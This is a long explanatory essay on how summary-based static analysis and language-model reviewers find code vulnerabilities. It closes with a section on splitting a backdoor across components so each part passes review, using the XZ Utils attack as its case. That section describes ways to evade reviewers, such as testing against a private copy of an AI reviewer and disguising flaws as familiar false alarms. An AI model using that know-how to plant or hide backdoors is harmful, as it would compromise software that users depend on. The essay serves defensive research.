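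Someone therefore has to choose the properties before the reviewers write their summaries. If a new kind of attack makes another property important, the old summaries may omit it, and the reviewers have to reread the code. Facebook's engineers faced this problem with their tool Zoncolan. They based its first rules on a list of the company's past severe bugs. When they discover a new kind of vulnerability, they decide whether Zoncolan could detect it and, if so, write a new rule and run it over all the existing code.

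### A worked lower bound

Even when the property is known, a summary can be too short, and the example program shows the minimum length. Suppose B may add any fixed number of bytes from 0 to 255. The combining step must determine whether the program overflows C's buffer. It has full information about A and C but only a summary of B, which B's reviewer wrote without knowing anything about A or C.

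Take any two versions of B, one that adds *j* bytes and one that adds *k*, where *j* is smaller. There is always a choice of A and C for which the right answers differ. Let A pass on up to 100 bytes, and let C's buffer hold 100 + *j*:

```
B adds j bytes:   longest input to C is 100 + j, which fits
B adds k bytes:   longest input to C is 100 + k, which overflows
```

If both versions of B had the same summary, the combining step would receive the same information in both cases and would have to give the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them. So no two versions can share a summary, and an exact summary needs 256 possible values, or 8 bits. Eight bits are enough because the summary can be the number of bytes that B adds.

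The previous section showed by example that bare verdicts can fail, and this argument shows how badly. A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is one bit, so at least 128 of the 256 versions of B must share a verdict. For any two versions that share a verdict, some choice of A and C makes the combining step misjudge a program. A better reviewer for B doesn't help, because even a perfect reviewer can send only one bit.

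A summary with fewer than 8 bits can still avoid misses if it rounds the header length up. With 4 bits, it could sort the possible lengths into 16 groups of 16 and report the largest number in the group. B's 8-byte header would become "at most 15 bytes". With a 256-byte buffer in C, the combining step would accept A only if its limit were 241 bytes or less, even though 248 would be safe. With a single bit, the summary could report either "at most 8 bytes" or "at most 255 bytes". The first is exact for the current header, but if a developer made the header one byte longer, the combining step would reject any A with a limit above one byte.

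A summary of B needs only one bit if B's reviewer already knows what to look for. If A passes on up to 250 bytes and C's buffer holds 256, the system can ask whether B adds more than 6 bytes, and a yes or no is enough to tell whether the buffer can overflow. The stated interfaces in the previous section work like this. B's reviewer gets the information about A and C in the question, so the combining step doesn't need the details of B. But the system has to work out the 6-byte limit first and ask again whenever A or C changes.

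The same reasoning applies to taint. If a procedure has one input and one output, the output is either never tainted, tainted only when the input is, or always tainted. For any two of these behaviors, there is surrounding code that is vulnerable with one and not with the other, so an exact summary needs three values. A one-bit verdict is again too small, but two bits are enough.

Both examples are unusually simple. If B's header grew with the length of the message, or if B sometimes shortened the message, the summary would have to be longer because there would be more versions of B to tell apart. A summary that could answer every possible question about B would have to distinguish any two versions that ever behave differently, which amounts to describing everything B does.

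### What summaries lose in practice

Real tools also leave out information they need to check their target property, because computing it would take too long or they can't see the relevant code.

Pulse-X limits how many times it follows a loop and how many separate cases it tracks. The limit on cases made it miss a bug in `chopup_args`, an OpenSSL procedure that requests memory and then writes to it without checking that the request succeeded. The unchecked write happens only if a counter is zero when the procedure starts, so Pulse-X classified the error as latent. The program's main procedure sets the counter to zero before the call, and Pulse-X should have combined the two facts and reported a manifest error. But the call comes after 20 conditional statements and 2 loops, and the tool reached its limit before reaching the call, so it never used its correct summary of `chopup_args`. Unless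 a tool also records that it stopped early, the step that combines summaries can't distinguish an incomplete summary from a complete one.

When a call could run any of several procedures, Zoncolan allows for all of them, which avoids missing flows but adds some that may never occur. When Pulse-X can't find the code behind a call, it assumes, more optimistically, that the call changes only its return value and the data the caller explicitly gave it access to.

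In OpenSSL, this assumption produced false alarms. Pulse-X reported one leak because it couldn't detect that a library had returned the address of memory that the program would keep using. Ignoring every report that involved unknown code would have removed all the false alarms that Le and colleagues saw in OpenSSL, but also 5 of the 15 real bugs. They also had to specify by hand that OpenSSL's main procedure for requesting memory behaves like the standard one, because that procedure makes the request through an address that the program sets while running. The reliability of such summaries depends on the people who write them.

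Shared memory causes a different problem. A summary usually describes what a procedure does when nothing interferes with it, but many programs run several threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time. According to the 2015 description of Infer, the tool's mathematical model did not account for concurrent threads, so its results might not cover everything that could happen when threads interfere with each other.

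Checking every possible order of events is out of the question. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018), in *RacerD*, calculate that two threads of only 40 instructions each could interleave in so many ways that a computer checking a billion of them per second would need over 3.4 million years. RacerD, which is part of Infer, instead records in each summary which data a procedure reads or writes, whether it holds a lock (which only one thread can hold at a time), and whether it runs only on the app's main thread. It then compares the summaries in pairs. In one of the paper's examples, here with simpler names, four procedures use the same counter:

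| Procedure | What it does to the counter | Main thread only | Holds the lock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `start` | Writes | Yes | Yes |
| `show` | Reads | Yes | No |
| `export` | Reads | No | Yes |
| `update` | Writes | No | Yes |

Without `update`, the program is safe. `start` and `show` can't run at the same time because both run on the main thread, `start` and `export` can't both hold the lock, and `show` and `export` only read. Adding `update` creates a data race, because it can change the counter on another thread while `show` is reading it without the lock. A reviewer who saw only `update` would see that it takes the lock before writing and would probably think it was carefully written.

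RacerD finds this race because both procedures refer to the counter by the same name. If one of them reached the same memory under a different name, RacerD could miss the race. Blackshear and colleagues accepted this limitation because working out which names refer to the same memory is hard, and they cared more about avoiding false alarms than about finding every race. This worked well for ordinary development. In just over a year, Facebook's developers fixed more than 2,500 issues RacerD flagged, and people reported only three missed races, all caused by bugs in RacerD that have since been fixed. But that count includes only misses found in production, and nobody had been writing code to exploit the limitation.

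## How well do language models judge code with little, selected or full context?

Conventional tools find only the kinds of flaw described to them in advance. Junming Liu and Marcel Böhme, in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, sampled 50 recent vulnerabilities and judged that 21 fit no general rule such a tool could apply. Some depended on who should be allowed to do what, and others on whether a check was adequate for its purpose. Language models can look for these flaws because they can often work out what a piece of code is for. How well they find them depends partly on how much of the program they see and who selects that part.

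### One function at a time

Liu and Böhme's system, CREED, gives a model a single function and prompts it to identify what the function does, infer what the developer must have believed while writing it, judge whether each belief is reasonable, and work out when that belief would be false.

One of their examples is CVE-2026-25222, in the sign-in code of a program called PolarLearn. In simplified form:

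```
sign_in(email, password):
    user = look up email
    if there is no such user, return "invalid credentials"
    scramble the password and compare it with the stored copy
    if they match, sign the user in
    otherwise return "invalid credentials"
```

The developer returned the same error for an unknown email address and a wrong password, presumably so that nobody could use the form to find out who has an account. CREED inferred that the developer relied on the identical errors for this, and accepted that as standard practice. It then found that the protection fails because the program scrambles the password only if the account exists, so an attacker can tell from a slower refusal that it does. None of the other methods that Liu and Böhme tested found this flaw.

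The table compares CREED with three of those methods. All four used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. A second model compared each finding with the official description of the vulnerability and its fix, and the researchers confirmed every match by hand. The last column counts cases where a method explained the flaw in the vulnerable function and did not report it in the fixed one.

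| Method | Flaws explained, of 50 | Findings | Findings per flaw explained | Correct on both versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CREED | 39 | 310 | 7.9 | 33 |
| General prompt with extended thinking | 34 | 384 | 11.3 | 26 |
| Step-by-step expert prompt | 27 | 141 | 5.2 | 27 |
| Several agents that debate the findings | 21 | 69 | 3.3 | 20 |

CREED's explanation of 39 of 50 flaws from single functions doesn't contradict Risse and colleagues, who found that a function's own code was never enough to determine whether it was vulnerable. CREED makes a smaller claim, such as "This function crashes if its caller passes null", which is true or false whatever the callers do. Such a claim resembles the latent errors that Pulse-X records, except that a language model wrote it and it is unproven.

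In Liu and Böhme's design, a human auditor still has to find out whether the condition can occur. In an isolated review, the combining step would have to do this, and it would need facts about the neighbouring code that the function's reviewer never had.

Liu and Böhme checked the first finding for each of the 50 functions by hand. Thirty-seven findings described real vulnerabilities, including 14 other than the ones they were looking for. In 10 of the 13 false findings, CREED had stated the condition correctly, but a caller or a called function prevented it from occurring. A combining step with accurate information about those functions could have dismissed all 10, leaving 37 real vulnerabilities among 40 findings.

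Dismissing findings without that information causes more flaws to be missed. When CREED supplied the debating agents with findings, they reduced the number of findings per explained flaw to 2.8, but explained only 18 flaws instead of 39.

There could also be too many conditions to check. CREED produced about six findings per function, so 10,000 functions would yield around 62,000 at the same rate. Ordinary functions might produce fewer, since every function in this sample had a known vulnerability. Even so, checking is already the slow part of the work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*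 describes 27 of the model's findings, 13 of which overstated the severity. The article notes that severity depends partly on what an attacker needs beforehand, which is hard to determine from source code.

The sample also favours isolated review, because Liu and Böhme kept only functions that contained the root cause. They discarded 10 of the 60 functions they examined because those had only changed in the same fix or called the defective function. The results therefore don't show whether a reviewer would recognise a flaw when only part of it is in the function under review.

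More code also would not have helped with every miss. One function checked whether a user had permission to share a file, but not whether the user had permission to download it. CREED missed the flaw because requiring both permissions for sharing is that application's own policy.

### Following a value from function to function

Between one function and the whole program, a system can fetch the code that seems relevant. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REPOAUDIT*, built an agent that does this for three kinds of memory bug. They illustrate it with a bug in a networking library, simplified here:

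```
field2json(field):   json = null
                     if field is a list, json = a new array
                     ...
                     return json

parse_msg(message):  item = field2json(field)
                     use the object that item points to
```

An ordinary program first finds each place where the code creates a null. For the null in `field2json`, the model receives only that function and traces where the null can go. It finds that the function can return null if the field isn't a list. The agent stores this result, looks up which functions call `field2json`, then gives the model `parse_msg` and asks about the returned null. The model finds that `parse_msg` uses the null without checking for it.

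The agent then tests the suspected bug in two ways. A conventional tool rejects any step that contradicts the order in which the statements can run, and the model checks whether the conditions along the full path contradict each other. RepoAudit follows a value through at most four functions, so it misses bugs with longer paths.

Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RepoAudit found 40 real bugs in 15 projects and raised 11 false alarms. Of the 40 bugs, 21 spanned more than one function. The projects averaged 251,000 lines and cost $2.54 each to check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is from 2024, and many newer models perform better.

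Guo and colleagues then gave the same model the code for these bugs directly. It found 1 bug when given only the function where the failure occurred, and 10 when given all the functions on the path to the failure. RepoAudit necessarily scores 40 on this set, because the set consists of the bugs it found, but the comparison between 1 and 10 is fair.

Lack of context doesn't fully explain the score of 1. Nineteen of the bugs were each contained in a single function, and the model still missed 18 of them. In one of the missed bugs, a Linux function requested memory and then returned early after an error without releasing it. The whole mistake was visible, but the model overlooked the branch that handled the error. Selecting what to read helped even inside a function. When the researchers removed the instruction to pick out the statements that affect the value, RepoAudit found 21 bugs instead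 of 40, and its false alarms rose from 11 to 31.

RepoAudit reads one function at a time, much as an isolated reviewer would, but each question depends on the previous answer. An earlier system, LLMDFA, instead summarises every function before anyone knows which questions will matter. It needed 165 times as many prompts on average, even when Guo and colleagues limited it to functions on the paths of known bugs. Knowing what to look for saves a great deal of computation here, just as it shortened the summary of B in the previous section. But the reviewers have to wait for each other, and an injected answer can influence the next question.

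The test of CREED also included RepoAudit, which had access to the full repositories and explained 1 of the 50 vulnerabilities. This result is weak evidence about the value of context, because only two of the 50 were of a kind that RepoAudit looks for.

### Querying a map of the code

*Graph Is the Verifier* (Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 99 of 138 functions needed outside evidence. Li and colleagues also trained a model to fetch that evidence itself. Their system, VulAgentRL, uses a code property graph, a map of a program whose nodes are pieces of code and whose links show function calls and the flow of data. The model starts with one function and can retrieve its callers, the functions it calls or the source of a value. In an example from the video player mpv, it searched for a check that might have made a piece of code safe, ruled it out, and traced the dangerous value to a web address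 supplied by the user.

They first trained a small model with 7 billion parameters to imitate investigations by Claude Opus 4.7, then trained it further by rewarding correct verdicts, correct types of flaw and relevant evidence. Every node has a number, so the training program could check the evidence by comparing the nodes the model cited with those Opus 4.7 had cited for the same function.

The main measure was a paired score. Each pair is a vulnerable function and its fixed version, and a model gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. A model therefore can't score well by flagging everything. Tossing a coin for each function would score 0.25 on average.

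| System | What it could see | Paired score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VulAgentRL, fully trained | The function and the graph | 0.378 |
| VulAgentRL, rewarded for verdicts alone | The function and the graph | 0.277 |
| VulAgentRL, imitation only | The function and the graph | 0.264 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The function | 0.273 |
| GPT-5.5 | The function | 0.152 |
| JitVul, an earlier agent | The function, its callers and the functions it calls | 0.051 |

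GPT-5.5's results show why it matters to test vulnerable and fixed functions in pairs. The model flagged 94% of the vulnerable functions, the highest rate among the outside systems, but also roughly four fifths of the fixed ones.

The fully trained VulAgentRL did better than Opus 4.7, the best general model tested. But VulAgentRL had trained for this exact task and could consult the graph during the scored test, while Opus 4.7 had neither advantage, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the extra context helped. Newer models have also overtaken both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

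Other rows suggest that access to context isn't enough. JitVul could look up neighbouring functions but still scored far below random guessing, which suggests that it usually gave both versions the same verdict. With imitation training alone, VulAgentRL averaged 7.6 queries per function but only matched Opus 4.7. After the full training, it scored higher with only 4.3 queries per function, so it seems to have learned which evidence to request.

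A score of 0.378 still means failing on most pairs. In a more realistic test with 16 safe functions for every vulnerable one, VulAgentRL caught 67% of the vulnerable functions, but only 11% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable.

CREED's result of 33 pairs out of 50 isn't comparable with VulAgentRL's, although it looks much better. CREED could report other flaws in a fixed function as long as it didn't report the one that developers had just removed, while VulAgentRL had to declare the function safe.

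### Adding more code

*Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, from February 2026, reports that adding surrounding code made two models slightly less accurate. The researchers trained each model on three datasets, once with the function alone and once with its callers, the functions it calls and shared variables added. Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points.

This is weak evidence about current systems. The two models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, are small, old classifiers that output a label without any reasoning. The researchers also limited the function and its context together to 1,024 tokens, about a page or two of code, which may have excluded much of the relevant context.

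Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*. They argue that earlier tests underestimated models by withholding information that a human would also need. They tested 13 larger models on 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs, and supplied context such as called functions and type definitions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, was right 67% of the time.

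One of their examples is a function that requests memory through `erealloc` and then writes to that memory. The name resembles `realloc`, a standard function that returns null when no memory is available. GPT-4o, given only the fixed version of the calling function, treated `erealloc` as if it did the same and reported a possible crash. But `erealloc` stops the program if the request fails, so the crash can't happen. The OpenSSL maintainer in the previous section made the opposite mistake about `app_malloc`.

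Missing context can also make a model overlook a flaw. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-2025-21982, in which a Linux driver uses the result of `devm_kasprintf` without checking for null. The declaration of `devm_kasprintf` doesn't mention null, but the function it gets its result from returns null when memory runs out. Qwen3-4B, a small model, consistently called the driver's function safe when given only that function, but found the missing check when also given the code of the other two.

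The *VULPO* study also raises an objection to the 67% figure. Li, Xu and colleagues used the fix to choose which context to supply, but a reviewer looking for an unknown flaw has no fix to go by. Their result is better read as what a model could do if somebody had already found most of the right code for it. DeepSeek-R1 also dates from early 2025, and newer models have overtaken it.

Giving the model the full context avoids the problem of selecting code, but the model then has to find the relevant part itself. In an early trial by Guo and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received all five functions around the `field2json` bug and reported that almost every pointer in them could be null. The much newer models in Cloudflare's test of malicious scripts, described in the first section, also did far worse on large files than on small ones. However, that test measured whether models recognised malicious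 code, not whether they could connect two distant parts of a program.

More context can therefore help or hurt. Seeing a few relevant functions can change a model's verdict from safe to vulnerable or the reverse, but irrelevant code makes those functions harder to use. A whole-program reviewer has the advantage only if it can find the relevant functions, for example by searching the code with tools.

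### How companies divide a codebase

Companies that search for vulnerabilities with AI have recently described using many agents with narrow tasks. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, assigned each agent a different file to focus on, so that the agents could work in parallel and wouldn't keep finding the same bugs. They first had Claude rate how likely every file was to contain an interesting bug, from 1 for files such as those that only define constants to 5 for files such as those that interpret raw data from the internet. They then started with the highest-rated files.

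The assigned file seems to be only a starting point, since the agents can apparently open other files. In the program with functions A, B and C, for example, the buffer size of 256 could be in a file of constants, where developers often put such numbers. That file would correctly get a low rating, because it contains no bug. An agent focusing on C could still open the file to look up the number, but an isolated reviewer of C would need someone to supply it.

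OpenAI's agent divides its work by time. *Codex Security* explains that it scans a repository one commit (a recorded set of changes) at a time. *Codex Security now in research preview* adds that the agent first analyses the repository and writes a threat model, which describes what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The agent then uses the threat model as context for its search.

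Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the most detailed account, based on using Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories. Cloudflare first asked a single coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a repository. It estimates that one session on 100,000 lines usefully covered perhaps 0.1% of what needed checking before the context filled up. The agent then had to compress its notes, which could discard earlier findings.

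Cloudflare replaced this with a series of stages. One agent, helped by subagents, reads the repository and documents its architecture. About fifty agents then search at the same time, each for one class of attack in one area, and each can send out helpers to explore. Another agent rereads the code and tries to disprove every finding, but can't add findings of its own. Agents also list areas they covered poorly, and the system assigns those areas again.

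A later stage deals with conditional reports. When Cloudflare confirms a flaw in a shared library, it starts one agent for each repository that uses the library. Each agent determines whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw from outside the system. Cloudflare calls this the most important stage. It also found that the model did better when asked separately whether code was buggy and whether an attacker could reach the bug.

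Cloudflare's experience is the closest thing to a direct comparison, with a recent model, between one reviewer for a whole repository and many reviewers with narrow tasks. Cloudflare concludes that the narrow tasks covered more, but it publishes no scores. There is no known published measurement comparing per-file and whole-repository review with current models. Cloudflare's experience is stronger evidence for dividing the work than for isolating the agents, because its agents shared the architecture document and could explore the code.

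The account also suggests that some models are much better than others at combining bugs. Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same stages, and they found many of the same underlying bugs but tended to stop after describing them. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a working attack. A weak model assigned to combine the reviewers' findings might therefore miss a cross-component flaw even if they had reported every part of it.

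### What model-written summaries leave out

The architecture document and the threat model are both model-written summaries, and an omission in either can lead every later agent away from a flaw. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* tells users to edit the threat model first if findings are missing from areas they care about. That works when the user already knows which areas should have produced findings.

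*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* tested summaries of individual functions. Its system, CPRVul, has GPT-4.1 write a short security profile of each caller, called function and shared variable. A caller's profile records where its data comes from, whether it has cleaned the data and how it uses the result. The profile of a called function gives a risk level and a reason, such as "Performs memory copy without bounds checking". GPT-4.1 then ranks the profiles by relevance, and a second model, trained to explain its reasoning, judges the function using the highest-ranked profiles as context.

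The profiles contributed only a little. Removing the profiling and ranking lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Removing the reasoning instead lowered it by 12.5 to 21.4 points, to just above chance. Adding profiles to the older classifiers, which don't reason, lowered their accuracy.

Like the taint summaries in the previous section, these profiles would not show whether the data fits in C's buffer, because none of their headings covers the buffer's size or the length of B's header.

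A profile of each function's general role may also leave out the order of events. A double free, in which a program releases the same memory twice, depends on which function releases the memory first and whether another does so later. CPRVul, which uses such profiles, did worse than a classifier without context on one set of double frees but better on another. Each set contained fewer than 30 functions, so the worse result may be due to chance.

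The error rate of model-written summaries is harder to determine. The CPRVul study doesn't report checking the profiles for errors. Ahmed and colleagues provide an indirect measure, having asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that newer ones have overtaken, to name the outside functions, variables and types needed to understand a vulnerability. Its answers were right for 83% of the functions they checked by hand, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Most wrong answers left out one or two necessary items or included unrelated ones.

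GPT-4.1 saw the fix and the official description of the vulnerability, and the researchers still accepted an answer with one unnecessary item. A reviewer summarising unfamiliar code has neither the fix nor the description, though a newer model might make up for that. Naming the right functions is also easier than correctly describing what they do.

Even an 83% success rate would be a problem for flaws that depend on several summaries. If three summaries each had an independent 83% chance of including what was needed, all three would include it only 57% of the time. Real errors probably aren't independent, since copies of one model tend to overlook the same things.

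RepoAudit stores narrower summaries, each about one value in one function, and a program can check part of each one. When Guo and colleagues turned off both of the agent's checks, false alarms rose from 11 to 38, while the number of real bugs found stayed at 40. But the checks can only test results the model has produced. If the model misses that a function can return null, RepoAudit stores nothing about that null for the checks to test.

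## Can a backdoor be divided so that every part passes review?

Most of the detection rates in the previous sections are for accidental flaws, which span components only by chance. These rates can overstate how well review works against an attacker who chooses where to put the flaw.

Suppose isolated reviewers catch 80% of the flaws contained in one file but only 20% of those that cross files, and accidental flaws are evenly split between the two kinds. In a test on accidental flaws, the reviewers would catch 50%. An attacker who knows that each reviewer sees only one file would always choose a flaw that crosses files, which the reviewers would catch 20% of the time. An attacker with a private copy of the reviewer could lower that rate further by submitting only a version that the copy had passed.

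It may also be impossible to tell from the code whether a flaw is deliberate. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "bugdoor" for a backdoor that its author could plausibly explain as an honest mistake. The overflow in the program with functions A, B and C would qualify. It is therefore better for reviewers to ask what each part could do than whether it looks malicious, since developers should fix the overflow whether or not it was deliberate.

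### The XZ Utils backdoor

The backdoor in the XZ Utils compression tools depended on pieces in several places. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan started sending small, harmless changes to the project. Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin to hand over some of the work, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor.

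The target was OpenSSH, a program for logging in to servers remotely. An attacker with the right secret key could have run commands on an affected server without logging in. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ's compression library itself, but Debian and several other Linux distributions (operating systems assembled from many projects) had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which manages a system's services. Systemd's library used XZ's, so the modified OpenSSH loaded both.

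| Piece | Where it was | Why it looked ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden harmful code | Test files in XZ's repository | Compression software needs unusual and damaged files for its tests |
| A build script that extracted the hidden code | XZ's release archive, but not its repository | Release archives often contain extra build files |
| A feature for choosing between versions of a function when a program starts | XZ's source code | It made the library slightly faster |
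| The connection between OpenSSH and XZ | Code from systemd and the distributions | It had a legitimate purpose |

A release archive is a packaged copy of the source code that a project publishes with each new version. Many distributions built XZ from this archive rather than from the repository, where developers normally review changes. The last piece in the table, the feature for choosing functions, came from an account other than Jia Tan's. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, conclude that it is still unclear whether the feature was a genuine improvement or part of the plan.

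Przymus and Durieux collected 1,020 commits from the project, and only eight contained malicious code. Much of Jia Tan's work was documentation and translations. Collin later reviewed the changes one by one, and the notes on Tukaani, the project's website, mark nearly all of them as "OK". One change excluded from the repository the build file that would contain the trigger. Collin judged this change correct even knowing about the attack, because developers' tools normally add that file when they prepare a build.

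Nobody discovered the backdoor by reviewing the code. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024), a database developer at Microsoft, describes noticing that logins used a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool reported errors. A refused login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March, about five weeks after the release. By then, the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of the distributions.

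Cox records that users of Red Hat's distributions began seeing memory-checker errors on 4 March, weeks before Freund discovered the backdoor. Jia Tan published a supposed fix with a misleading explanation, then changed the hidden code to stop the errors. So the running system had shown signs of the backdoor, but an innocent-sounding explanation was enough to divert attention from them.

### What each kind of reviewer could have seen

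Reviewers who saw the repository only one file at a time would have had little chance of finding the backdoor. The hidden code was in compressed files, which a reviewer can't read like source code. Freund noted that no test in the first backdoored release used these files, which might have seemed suspicious to someone who compared them with the tests. But Collin points out that the test script automatically tries every file of this kind in the folder, so developers can add one without mentioning it anywhere else. The reviewer of the new feature would have seen a plausible way to make the library faster.

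Someone reviewing the whole repository at once would have done little better. Collin (writing as Larhzu, 2024) explains in *xz backdoor* that the planted files are harmless without the trigger, which was never in the repository. Even a perfect analysis of the repository would therefore have found no working backdoor.

The release archive contained both the hidden code and the script that extracted it. A reviewer who saw only the script might have become suspicious because it decoded data from elsewhere in the project and ran the result, although the changes were disguised as routine build code. Comparing the script with the standard version, which many projects use, would also have revealed the additions.

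Summaries could have worked too. If one summary had recorded that the build runs code extracted from the test files, and another that nobody can tell what those files contain, combining the two would have given good reason to stop the release. But summaries covering only the library's functions would have left out the build script.

In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) tested a summary-based review on the compiled library, after the build had inserted the hidden code. Their system finds the functions that differ between two versions of a program. A model summarises each one, using the summaries of any changed functions it calls, and scores how sensitive the function's behaviour is, for instance whether it opens network connections or overwrites system files. Finally, the system prompts the model to judge whether the five highest-scoring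 functions make the update look malicious.

In the XZ update, 79 functions differed, and both GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini ranked the planted ones among the top five. GPT-5 judged the update malicious from either model's summaries. GPT-5 mini judged it malicious from GPT-5's summaries but benign from its own. GPT-5 mini's summaries contained enough evidence for GPT-5 to reach the right verdict, so the weak point was GPT-5 mini's final judgement.

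GPT-5 didn't need information about OpenSSH to flag one planted function as suspicious. It described the function's behaviour as "atypical for liblzma", XZ's library. However, OpenAI released GPT-5 more than a year after the attack became public, so its training data may have included descriptions of the attack.

Udeshi and colleagues also added three kinds of malware to updates of six other projects. The best set-up, using GPT-5 mini, caught 64% of the infected updates, and 98% of its alarms were correct. But three quarters of the updates in the test were infected. The figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean updates. At that rate, if only one update in 1,000 were malicious, roughly one alarm in 60 would be correct. The test also provides little evidence about distributed backdoors, because the code for each kind of malware was in a single source file.

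*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes a check that doesn't require anyone to understand the code. XZ is built once from the repository and once from the release archive, and the compiled libraries are compared. The two libraries were identical for a clean version, but for the backdoored version the one built from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210. Comparing the source files would have been less useful, because archives often differ from repositories for legitimate reasons.

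But Malka's first comparison of the backdoored version found no difference. The backdoor activated only during builds for certain distributions, and NixOS, the one Malka used, wasn't among them. The difference appeared only after Malka imitated the conditions that activated the backdoor. A distribution using this check would therefore learn whether the archive had altered that distribution's build, but not whether the archive was safe for everyone.

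### Would a different boundary have stopped it?

After the discovery, some people suggested that distributions build from repositories instead of release archives. In the Debian mailing list thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat objected that if Debian had done so, the attacker would have put the missing piece in the repository. Another participant replied that more developers now build and test from the repository, which might have made a difference.

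In another message to the Debian mailing list (2024), a packager adds that developers are comfortable challenging a commit that looks odd, even from a project's main author. The packager routinely compared archives with repositories and had assumed that other packagers had tools for this, but it turned out that not everyone made the comparison.

Bernat is probably right that the attacker would have adapted, but having to hide the script where more people were likely to read it would have made the attack harder. The same applies to isolated review. If the designers start checking one kind of boundary, an attacker will look for another, so they should ask whether they are reviewing every possible route between the parts.

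### Parts that act together must interact

If a harmful result depends on two parts of a program, one must influence the other, or both must influence something else. That influence needs a route, such as a call, shared data, a build step or a setting. Without a route, each part would behave as it does alone, so any harmful action would be one that a single part could already perform.

This gives defenders two chances to find a distributed backdoor, the first of which is at the harmful action. In the program with A, B and C, a worst-case reviewer would flag C no matter how the attacker wrote A and B. The attacker could avoid the flag by adding a length check to C, but that would also remove the flaw.

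A backdoor can therefore be divided so that every part passes reviewers who clear code because it looks ordinary, but at least one part will fail if reviewers check soundly for the relevant property and assume the worst about everything they can't see. Even then, the report about C might be one of thousands, because reviewers who assume the worst also flag most safe functions. The attacker would want the flaw to look like the false alarms people have learned to dismiss.

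The second chance to detect the backdoor is to trace the route between its parts. A backdoor that needs several parts can't work without such a route, though an attacker can choose a long or unusual one. With a complete record of interactions and the relevant summaries, the combining step could confirm the flaw and dismiss similar reports about safe code.

The XZ backdoor went from the test files through the build script into the compression library, then through systemd's library to OpenSSH. Breaking any of these links would have stopped the attack on OpenSSH. On 29 February 2024, a developer who apparently knew nothing about the backdoor proposed that systemd's library stop loading the XZ library automatically, as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies. Cox writes that this change would apparently have defeated the attack.

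The record has to include what the parts share with the outside world as well as what they send each other. Programs P and Q in an earlier section never exchanged a message, but together they revealed a secret because both received it and an observer could see both outputs.

### Why the author's intentions matter less to a sound check

A sound check covers every program within its scope, including programs written to evade it. If it proves that C can't write past the end of its buffer, that is true whether the author was careful, careless or malicious. The proof depends on the tool's assumptions, such as that no other part can overwrite C's memory. But an attacker can't invalidate the proof just by writing code that looks innocent.

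A heuristic check, which relies on signs that usually accompany a flaw, gives no such assurance, and most AI review is heuristic even when the reviewer can see the whole program. Udeshi and colleagues measured a 64% detection rate on malware that had not been revised to evade their system. The rate could be much lower against an attacker who knew which signs the system relied on.

A practical system can use both a sound tool to record every route by which data can reach a sensitive operation and a model to flag the routes that look dangerous. The model could still miss a dangerous route, but the attacker couldn't prevent the tool from recording it.

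### Incomplete records

A record of interactions is complete only if it covers everything that ends up in the running program. Some code doesn't exist until the build generates it. Other code arrives already compiled, or the program loads it only while running, perhaps from a location given in a setting.

Even finding the right source code can be hard. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 came directly from an archive that the hosting site generated automatically from the repository. For nine, the researchers couldn't identify exactly where the code came from. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, a later audit by a Debian developer, reports that 93% of Debian's source packages are in version control on Debian's own server, but that no system enforces that those copies match what Debian distributes.

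A whole-program reviewer has the same problem, since it can't read code it isn't given. Both kinds of reviewer can assume that missing code could do anything, but then they would flag most programs that load code while running. Reducing the amount of unreadable material is better. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects store the commands that generate a test file instead of the finished file. A reviewer could then read the commands and check that they produce the right data.

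The whole-program reviewer does have an advantage when all the code is available but the summaries omit an important kind of interaction. If the summaries don't record which files the build reads, isolated reviewers might never connect the test files with the build script. A reviewer with both in its context could notice the connection, though it might overlook it.

### Changes spread over time

The feature for choosing between functions was added to XZ in June 2023, eight months before the hidden code. A reviewer given only the latest change would not have seen the earlier one, even after reading every file the latest change touched.

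Approvals can also build on each other. In 2023, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software, to turn off the new feature when testing XZ. The request was plausible because the feature was incompatible with the service's tests. Lins and colleagues describe how an automated check labelled the request ready to merge because Jia Tan was already one of XZ's registered contacts, and how the service's maintainers quickly approved it. The request contained no malicious code, but it made the later backdoor harder to detect.

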